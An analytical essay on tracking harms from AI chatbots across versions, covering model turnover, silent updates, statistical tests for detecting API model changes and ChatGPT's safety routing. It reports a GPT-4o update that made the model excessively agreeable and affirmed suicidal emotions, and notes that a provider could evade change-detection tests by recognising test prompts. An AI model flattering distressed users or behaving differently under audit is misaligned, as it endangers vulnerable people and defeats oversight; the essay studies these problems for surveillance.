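Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted all users in its 0.1% figure, the share among people who had the choice was a good deal higher. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose half a million people used GPT-4o for six months. That is 250,000 person-years, and for a harm with a background rate of 1 per 10,000 person-years it gives 25 expected events, enough to detect a relative risk of about 1.5 if somebody records every case. These users had asked for the model back, or had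 at least deliberately selected it, and they had used one model for longer than almost anyone else. If an attachment to a chatbot can harm people, an analyst would look first at this group. But an analyst would struggle to find a baseline for them, because loneliness or distress may have come before the attachment.

A model can also disappear and return. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but export controls made it unavailable for about three weeks, until 1 July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that daily use of Fable 5 on the company's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. An analyst who looked only at volume would wrongly conclude that the same people were exposed to the model before and after the gap.

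### How fast developers move

Data from Vercel's gateway are the best public source on how quickly use shifts between versions. Its spring 2026 report covers seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. Traffic is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. The teams are developers running applications and agents, and they chose a service that advertises switching models by changing one line of code.

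On this gateway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's tokens within its first full month, although the older versions were still available. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Opus family's tokens that month. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also among the gateway's top models by volume two weeks after its release, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Usage also shifts outside launch periods. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models between the two months.

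By November, Vercel's data put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, with most traffic running on models less than two months old, as Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported. The two figures fit together. If new versions arrive steadily and each loses half its share every h weeks, the proportion of traffic on models older than t weeks is

2^(−t/h)

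If the share of traffic on older models halves every six weeks, then after two months (8.7 weeks) 37% of traffic would be on older models and most of it, 63%, would be on newer ones.

An earlier figure from Vercel fits less well. In July 2026, 81% of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months before, leaving 19% on older ones. A six-week half-life would leave 5%. Getting to 19% takes a half-life of about 11 weeks:

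h = 26 / log₂(1/0.19) ≈ 11 weeks

Turnover may have sped up between July and November. It is at least as likely that the decline is not a smooth exponential, and that models lose share quickly for a month or two and then lose the rest slowly.

There are two reasons to think that a six-week half-life overstates how fast exposure disappears. The first is that total use is growing. The half-life measures a model's share of tokens, and the total on Vercel's gateway doubled between May and July. If the total doubles every two months, a model whose share halves in six weeks loses only about a fifth of its tokens in that time. Something like this happened when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. By the last week of the month, K3 had 82% of the Kimi family's tokens, but the older Kimi models had lost very little volume, so nearly all of K3's use was new.

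The other reason is that tokens are not people. K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, its predecessor, because developers gave it long agent tasks. If the rest of the Kimi family used tokens at K2.5's rate, K3's 82% of tokens came from only about 27% of requests:

(0.82/12) / (0.82/12 + 0.18) ≈ 0.27

If a harm depends on how many people talk to a model, most of the exposure to it would still have come from the older versions.

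Turnover looks slower and more varied when measured by customers rather than tokens. *The AI colander* estimates that models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40% of their customers after five months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. If customers left at a steady rate, 8% retention would imply a half-life of about six weeks, and 40% nearly four months. These half-lives are rough because customers rarely leave at a steady rate.

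### The customers who stay

Not every company can switch models by changing one line. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the previous 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found it close to effortless.

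The survey and the gateway data describe different customers, so they don't contradict each other. Teams that built their products to switch between models do so often, while a company that spent months adjusting prompts and checks to one model has good reason to keep it until the provider forces a change. Hospitals, banks and public agencies seem more likely to be in the latter group, which would make official life a better guide than half-life to how long their versions stay in use.

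Even on the gateway, many teams keep using old models. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* shows the share of teams using each model between mid-August and mid-November 2026. In that period, 10.2% of teams used Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and 7.0% used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from 2025. The Haiku figure slightly overstates the use of old models, because Haiku 4.5 was still the newest Haiku until 7 October, more than half of the period. The Gemini figure doesn't have this problem, because Google's much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was on the same list, at 7.5%. Even so, 3.7% of teams used 2.5 Flash more than any other model.

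Surveillance requires long, unbroken exposure to one version to find harms that develop slowly. Customers who stay with a version for a year provide that exposure, but a gateway whose customers mostly switch versions quickly has little of it.

### What is left when the notice arrives

A retirement notice is the most visible event in a version's life, but a last safety review prompted by one may come after most of the exposure is over. Under the same steady decline, the proportion of a version's lifetime use that has occurred after t weeks is 1 − 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life in weeks. The table applies this formula to both half-lives, counting from the version's peak and treating total use as constant.

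| Time since peak | Use already over, half-life 6 weeks | Use already over, half-life 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 50% | 31% |
| 12 weeks | 75% | 53% |
| 26 weeks | 95% | 81% |
| 44 weeks (when OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement) | 99% | 94% |
| 52 weeks (when Anthropic announced Sonnet 4.5's) | 99.8% | 96% |

Reports would also come too late. Hashiguchi and colleagues found median delays of 173 to 328 days for reports of unlisted drug reactions. If reports about AI versions took as long, a version with a six-week half-life would have lost 94% to more than 99% of its share before the typical report arrived.

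Because total use is growing, use of a given model falls more slowly than the table suggests, and for some models it does not fall at all. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, would shut down in December. In July, according to Vercel, 85% of the tokens that OpenAI gained on the gateway went to GPT-5 nano. Price seems to have mattered more to those developers than a shutdown five months away. In consumer chatbots, by contrast, the provider decides which model most people get, so exposure to a model stays high until the day of the switch and then drops almost to nothing.

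Retirement notices reach only part of the exposed group. When Anthropic and OpenAI announce a model's retirement, they email the customers actively using it. Under the six-week half-life, the developers who account for most of the model's use would have left months earlier and would get no email. Neither company uses its notice to ask for reports of harm before the model is retired.

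## Behaviour changes under an unchanged model name

Analysts can treat the time between a version's release and its retirement as one period of exposure only if the version behaves the same throughout. Its behaviour often changes because providers point an old name at a new model, or keep the weights but change the service around them. Outsiders may learn of these changes late or never.

### How one name comes to cover several systems

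The simplest way to change behaviour under an unchanged name is to point the name, or alias, at a new model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered the API model name deepseek-chat since May 2024. In DeepSeek's release notes, Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months, about one every two months. With V2.5, DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder to the new model and kept both names so that customers' software would keep working. A developer who wrote deepseek-chat into a program in May 2024 and never changed the code would have exposed the program's users to all ten releases. Because DeepSeek published these changes, an analyst could match a dated complaint to the right release.

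Developers can avoid a change in the model's behaviour by naming a fixed snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to do so among nine poor practices in software built on language models. Even with a fixed snapshot, everything around the weights can change.

A provider can edit the system prompt in minutes. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, ran on a wrongly modified system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

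Edits to safety filters are harder to document because few providers mention safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Dated public examples of unannounced filter edits are hard to find.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory and computing power and slightly changes the answers. Together AI, which hosts models that other companies have released for download, states that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, serves the same weights without stating the precision. This is a difference between hosts rather than a change over time, but a host that does not publish its precision can change it without customers knowing.

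In the clearest case of a changed reasoning budget, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time for 25 days. Providers also update a model's weights without changing its name, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Behaviour can also change unintentionally. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) lists the affected models and dates, based on Anthropic's own account.

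| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 16% of requests affected in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug affected the selection of likely next words | Haiku 3.5, almost two weeks | Degraded answers |

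According to an online summary of Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to follow it.

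If misrouted requests were five times as likely as correctly routed ones to get a dangerous answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate of dangerous answers by about 3%, which an analyst would almost certainly miss. Misrouting 16% would raise it by 64%. Sticky routing would concentrate the extra dangerous answers in a minority of users, so an analyst with records for each user would be much more likely to notice the increase than one with only totals.

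Anthropic was slow to find the cause from user complaints because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, creating what it called a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". It closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, in a status page notice titled *Model output quality* (2025). The company blamed the bugs alone. Willison's *17th September 2025* (2025) quotes its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

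### What providers disclose

The public knows about the changes to deepseek-chat and the Claude bugs because the companies chose to disclose them. To find out how much providers disclose in general, Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. They used 29 questions to assess each of nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four further questions cover seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Together AI and Groq.

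| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A changelog | 8 |
| Documentation of a version name that will not change | 5 |
| Notes on behaviour changes in individual versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
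| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Despite OpenAI's score, outsiders cannot check which snapshots the results in its forty-page safety report on GPT-5 describe. The report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to the snapshot names developers use, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Anthropic earned partial credit for stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions.

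The model host Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from the version's content, and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Evaluators who record the hash can later check whether a deployment is the same one they tested.

The scorecard has several limits. One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. The scores rest on public documents and ordinary API access, so a zero means the researchers found no public disclosure, and the company may still keep records. Part of Meta's API was behind a waiting list at the time. The totals also combine unlike things, giving a machine-readable changelog as many points as a verifiable link between the served model and its safety report.

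More importantly for surveillance, the scorecard misses silent updates, because an undisclosed change leaves no document to score. Counting them requires a trace in the service itself, such as the system_fingerprint field that OpenAI's API offered, which is supposed to identify the configuration behind an answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) recorded this field 69,600 times between 11 March and 10 May 2026, always sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account. Even the dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of the answers from any model.

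Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a stable reference, which seems right. It is less clear whether the models' behaviour changed 163 times, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and many of the differences may come from hardware or software with little effect on the answers. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

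### Comparing two samples of answers

Outsiders can instead send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. In the best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions, though *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) still cites it as showing a drop "without any version change". The result shows what could happen to a customer whose alias moved from one version to the other, but it is not evidence that a fixed snapshot drifts.

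Cost can also limit monitoring with benchmarks. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dropped the benchmark scores and asked only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their test uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. The one they recommend lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

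MMD = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, answers should be as similar between the samples as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero.

Here is a tiny invented example with one prompt, "What should I do about a headache?", and three answers from each month:

| January | March |
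|---|---|
| take an aspirin | see a doctor |
| take an aspirin | see a doctor |
| take some aspirin | take some aspirin |

The three January pairs match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The three March pairs match in 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1. The nine pairs that combine January with March match in 7 positions in total, an average of 0.78.

MMD = 2.33 + 1 − 2 × 0.78 ≈ 1.78

To judge whether 1.78 is large, the auditor pools the six answers and splits them into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. Four of these splits, including the real one, give 1.78, so if nothing had changed, a result this large would turn up 40% of the time (p = 0.4). Three answers a month are too few to show a change, even though the advice seems to have changed completely.

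Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. They collected an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt from each source. That is too many answers to try every division, so the auditor shuffles them at random, perhaps 1,000 times. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning (extra training on new examples) more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the new examples were code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages.

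They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, with a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven gave answers that did not match those produced by the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's services failed the test, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. No audit cost more than a dollar.

An auditor can run Llama on a private computer to get reference answers. For closed models such as Claude or GPT, the only reference is a sample from the same API, which someone has to collect before the change happens.

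*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found conditions in which the kernel test fails. On smaller models, its power to detect quantization stayed below 20%. On larger ones, the test did no better than chance when the quantized model produced only a fifth of the answers. Anthropic's routing bug affected 16% of requests at its worst, so this test could easily have missed it, although a misconfigured server may distort answers more than quantization does. Cai and colleagues also warn of false alarms, because the test can mistake one model running on different serving software for two different models.

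*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, which also requires a private copy of the model's weights. The auditor takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the private copy, then ranks the API's answer among the others by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

### Cheaper tests

Constant monitoring became affordable when researchers began checking a single token of output instead of whole answers. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These numbers vary between requests, so the auditor averages them over several requests, compares the averages from two periods, and uses the same kind of shuffling test to judge the difference. One letter is enough because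 almost any change to a model slightly shifts nearly all its outputs. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

Its weakness is that many services don't return the log probabilities it needs. Only 23% of those reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them, and Anthropic's API does not provide them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied to come first. With the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. On a border input the first token varies, and a slight change in the weights can break the tie. To find border inputs, the auditor sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then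 records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later needs only three new answers to each to check for a change.

If the model has not changed, three new answers to a prompt with a two-way tie will all be the same, and look like a broken tie, with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. With ten answers, the probability falls to 0.2%. If the tie has broken, the test will almost never miss it, because 50 earlier answers are practically certain to have included both tokens. To limit false alarms with only three answers, Chauvin and colleagues average the difference over the five prompts and report a change only if it lasts at least four days.

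The next table compares the methods on a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to open models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Costs are for hourly checks over a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the API must return | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
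| Kernel test | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The figures for border inputs come from a later version of the benchmark with more models, so small differences in AUC mean little. The differences in cost are far larger.

Hourly testing means 8,760 checks a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 438 alarms for a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter threshold when they monitored 189 services through log probabilities for more than four months in 2025, flagging a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months, and 34 of these affected models with openly available weights. They found none in 19 OpenAI services, which suggests that most of the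 fingerprints OpenAI returned in 2026 also had little effect on behaviour, though the two studies cover different periods.

They could not confirm the changes. Two of the hosts they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the border-input test found eight lasting changes. That is nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, but the sample is small and the researchers had selected cheap services. Together AI's changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

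### When a detected change matters for harm

These tests detect a change, but not what changed or whether anyone is worse off. One of the 37 suspected changes, at the host Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found that their distances between services correlated only moderately with differences in programming accuracy (R² = 0.39). Accuracy is itself a poor guide to harms such as encouraging a delusion.

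These tests can also miss harmful changes. If a provider loosens a filter that applies only to conversations about self-harm, the model will still give the same reply to the letter "x" and the same continuation of a Wikipedia passage. Most of the tests run on APIs, while many people at risk use chatbots, which may have different prompts and filters. A provider that recognised the test prompts could answer them with the old model, although nobody has shown that any provider does this.

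Testing directly for harm means choosing prompts that resemble dangerous situations and deciding in advance what counts as a failure. Chishti and colleagues propose that companies building on hosted models do this, with a separate pass mark for each type of risk. They tried it with 25 programming prompts on Claude models. Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could explain the difference just as well.

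Detecting a change in a rare harm takes far more runs than that. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations with people in distress, and an update doubles the rate. Even an auditor who knows the old rate exactly needs about 80,000 test conversations after the update to detect the doubling, enough to expect 8 dangerous answers at the old rate. The border-input test needs 15 one-word answers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend running that test constantly and using its alarms to decide when to start a larger investigation. Analysts counting harm reports can also split the count at the date of an alarm if they have no better record of when the system changed.

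## Tracing a harm report to the configuration that caused it

Analysts can split a count of harm reports at the date a system changed only if they can match each report to a date and a model. With chatbots they often can't, because that information is lost between the conversation and the database.

In a hypothetical case, a ChatGPT subscriber chooses GPT-4o from the menu on 20 September 2025 and talks to it most evenings about a separation. On 11 October the subscriber is hospitalized in a mental health crisis, and in December a relative reports the case. Which model should the report count against?

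### The router chooses the model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a mini version of each model, so at least four models could answer under the name GPT-5. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so the same question could go to the fast model one month and the reasoning model the next, even if neither model had changed.

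Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Five days after the launch, OpenAI let them choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*).

But users did not always get an answer from the model they chose. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month it was testing a broader version that also covered "sensitive and emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately and switched models only temporarily. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, and that even harmless personal messages often went to a stricter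 model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety.

For the invented subscriber, assuming the account was part of the test, the three weeks might have gone like this:

| Date | Subject of the message | Model that probably answered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | The separation, in general terms | GPT-4o |
| 28 September | Feeling unable to go on | A reasoning model or a GPT-5 variant |
| 28 September, a minute later | What to cook for dinner | GPT-4o |
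| 10 October | Feeling unable to go on | GPT-5 Instant, as updated on 3 October |

If the relative reports "GPT-4o", that is correct for most of the conversation and probably wrong for the messages an investigator would read first.

### Routing distorts comparisons between models

Even perfect records of which model answered would not allow a simple comparison, because a safety router deliberately gives one model the most dangerous conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations involve distress and all the harm occurs among them. The router catches 80% of these and sends them, and nothing else, to a special model that is exactly as safe as the ordinary one. The special model then handles 0.8% of all conversations and has 80% of the harm:

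(0.80 / 0.008) / (0.20 / 0.992) ≈ 500

The special model's harm rate looks 500 times as high as the ordinary model's. If the special model actually halved the risk, its rate would still look about 250 times as high. Antidepressants can appear to cause what the illness caused, and the same bias arises here, except that the provider's own software creates it. To remove the bias, an analyst has to compare distressed conversations on one model with distressed conversations on the other. That requires exposure figures broken down by conversation type as well as by model, which only the provider can produce.

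### Menus and fallbacks

OpenAI has since made routing less automatic. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model, and by March 2026 it had moved the old Auto function into a "Configure" menu, as The Decoder reported. But names are still hard to interpret. The table shows which model answered in late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

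| What the user has | What answers |
|---|---|
| A free account, default settings | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| A paid account with the newer menu, set to "Latest" | GPT-6.2 |
| A paid account with the older menu, set to "GPT-6" | GPT-6 Sol |
| "GPT-6" at the "Pro" thinking level | GPT-6 Astra |
| A $200 Pro account that has used up its weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance | GPT-5.6 Thinking |

The "Pro" option stays on GPT-6 even for users whose other options have moved to GPT-6.2. For free accounts, OpenAI lists the model as GPT-6 Luna in its 7 October release notes but as GPT-5.6 Luna on its help page. OpenAI may have changed its plans or left one page out of date, but an investigator could not tell which from public documents.

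Workplace administrators can also change the model. A setting described in OpenAI's enterprise help pages sends reasoning requests from Auto to a smaller model, Thinking mini. An employee who complained about Auto would have no particular reason to know about the setting.

Even an exact model name is not enough to identify the configuration. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without changing the name, so a complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" also needs a date.

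### What users and developers can see

A careful user can find out something about the model at the time. In August 2025, ChatGPT began showing which model had produced an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button, The Decoder noted. Turley also said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but the system he described could switch models on every message, so the user would have to ask at the right moment. A relative who asks later will learn only which model is active then.

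Users may see no sign that Instant passed their request to Thinking. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5, ChatGPT shows a record of the model's reasoning when a user picks Thinking, but may not show one after Instant switches to Thinking if the reasoning is brief.

ChatGPT's memory sources feature shows users only some of the saved details and past chats that shaped an answer, Neowin reported. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes another kind of stored context. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations that contained warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them if a later conversation suggests a serious risk.

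These summaries seem to help. In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the whole set of updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. But OpenAI keeps the summaries only for a limited time, so this part of the configuration may be gone by the time somebody investigates.

Developers who use an API get more information. Each response normally has a "model" field, which can contain a dated snapshot name, and developers can save it with the time of the request. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this field is only the provider's assertion, and they found that no provider in their sample disclosed routing in its API responses. If the field contains an alias, the developer needs to know which model it pointed to that day, and most providers don't publish that.

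### No box for the version

By December the relative has a product name, perhaps a model name, and a saved conversation. The table shows how much of this the reporting forms would collect in the main public schemes for AI incidents and in FDA's scheme for medical devices.

| Scheme | Who reports | Fields that identify the version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with human review | None that the OECD describes |
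| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Collected from news coverage | None |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone | Name and version, optional |
| EU draft template for high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Model, software version, firmware version, serial and lot numbers |
| EU template for the most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | "The model involved" |
| California critical safety incidents | Developers and the public | None required by law |
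| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, hospitals, the public | Model, serial and lot numbers, unique device identifier |

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD framework and describes the two databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AI Incident Database, classifies incidents with one taxonomy of 70 criteria and another of 18. These cover the AI system, sector, location and type of harm, among other things. The OECD's monitor has 27 criteria, and its incident details consist of an ID number, a date, a country and a link to a news article. Because the monitor is built from news stories, it could hardly record the model snapshot, which journalists seldom know either.

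The OECD framework has an optional free-text box for the system's "name and version", which is criterion 8 of 29. The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the system's role in the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date of the incident is also optional, which is strange because a relative can supply it without technical knowledge, and an analyst could often use it to work out the version from the provider's release notes. Another optional box is for steps to reproduce the incident, which are of little use once the model has been withdrawn.

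The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has the most version fields of the AI schemes, but they seem to be designed for physical equipment. A provider can enter a firmware version and a lot number, but the form has no field for the underlying language model, the system prompt or the router. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool built on another company's model. The tool's maker could correctly enter "software version 4.2" both before and after the underlying model changed. The maker could explain the change in the free-text description, but free text is harder to search and count than a field. When the Commission published the form for comment in September 2025, it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting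 template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

A consumer chatbot would not normally count as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's reporting form for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", published on 4 November 2025, could apply to the invented case (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider must name the model and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. Deadlines range from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 10 days for a death, and the provider must keep its documentation for at least five years. This is the most useful of the AI schemes for tracing a version, because the provider also holds the logs. However, on the wording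 that act legal gives, a provider could identify "the model involved" simply as "GPT-5" and still comply.

California's law requires less. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The state's emergency services office runs the portal and accepts confidential reports from the public, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The office could ask for a model name, though the law does not require one. Most complaints about chatbots would not qualify. The first critical safety incident listed in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is unauthorised access to a model's weights.

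### What lawsuits identify

Court complaints tend to be more specific than harm report forms because lawyers often have the whole conversation. The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025 after his suicide, and their complaint names GPT-4o as a cause. Seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025 also concerned GPT-4o.

The model name alone does not identify the version. Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on 11 April 2025, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o more than once during that period. On 25 April, two weeks after he died, OpenAI released an update that, according to The Decoder, made the model so agreeable that it affirmed suicidal emotions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. An analyst who treated GPT-4o as one product could easily count his death as evidence against that update.

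The dates on the transcripts make it possible to rule out that update. But a court would need OpenAI's internal records to determine which system prompt or filter was in force for a given message.

### What misattribution costs

Suppose two versions of a chatbot have equal use and 10 expected events each. Version A triples the risk and version B does nothing, so A has 30 events and B has 10. Now suppose 30% of the reports about each version name the other one:

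A: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24
B: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16

The mix-up has shrunk the difference between the versions from threefold to 1.5-fold. With 10 expected events, the alarm line from the earlier formula is 15.2, so both versions now exceed it and the harmless one looks dangerous. If the versions were equally risky, a split at least as uneven as the original 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 24 to 16 about 27% of the time. An analyst would have good evidence that something was wrong with the chatbot but almost none about which version to withdraw.

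An analyst who knows the error rate can recover the true difference. If a fraction m of reports is attributed to the wrong version, the observed difference is (1 − 2m) times the true one. Here m is 0.3 and the observed difference is 8, so the true difference is 8/0.4 = 20. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the random error by 2.5, and making up for that takes 2.5² ≈ 6 times as many reports. The analyst also has to estimate m, for example by checking a sample of reports against the provider's logs. At m = 0.5, the reports contain no information about which version was at fault.

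Errors do more damage when one version has far more users than the other, as happens just after a release. Suppose the old version has 90 events, the new one has 10, and both are harmless. If 30% of reports go to the wrong version, the new one appears to have

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 34

events against 10 expected, a relative risk of 3.4 for a version that harms nobody. An error rate of 30% is an assumption, but errors in this direction are easy to imagine. People often report late, and somebody filling in a form months afterwards is likely to give the name that is on the screen that day.

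### Device identifiers and batch numbers

Medical regulators have tried to get exact product versions into harm reports. Since 2013, FDA has been phasing in a unique device identifier (UDI) for medical devices, a code on the label that people and machines can read. A fixed part of the code identifies the maker and model, and a variable part can include production details such as the lot, serial number or expiry date. For downloaded software, the maker must put the version number in the variable part. Because there is no package to print the code on, the software must display it at startup or through a menu command such as "About". FDA's device report form has a field for the code.

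This two-part code is close to what an AI report needs. The fixed part could identify the model snapshot, and the variable part could identify the revision of the system prompt and filters. But the device rules assume that a product has one version at a given time, so a single code on an "About" page is enough. A chatbot with a router can send requests to different models, so the code would have to go with every answer.

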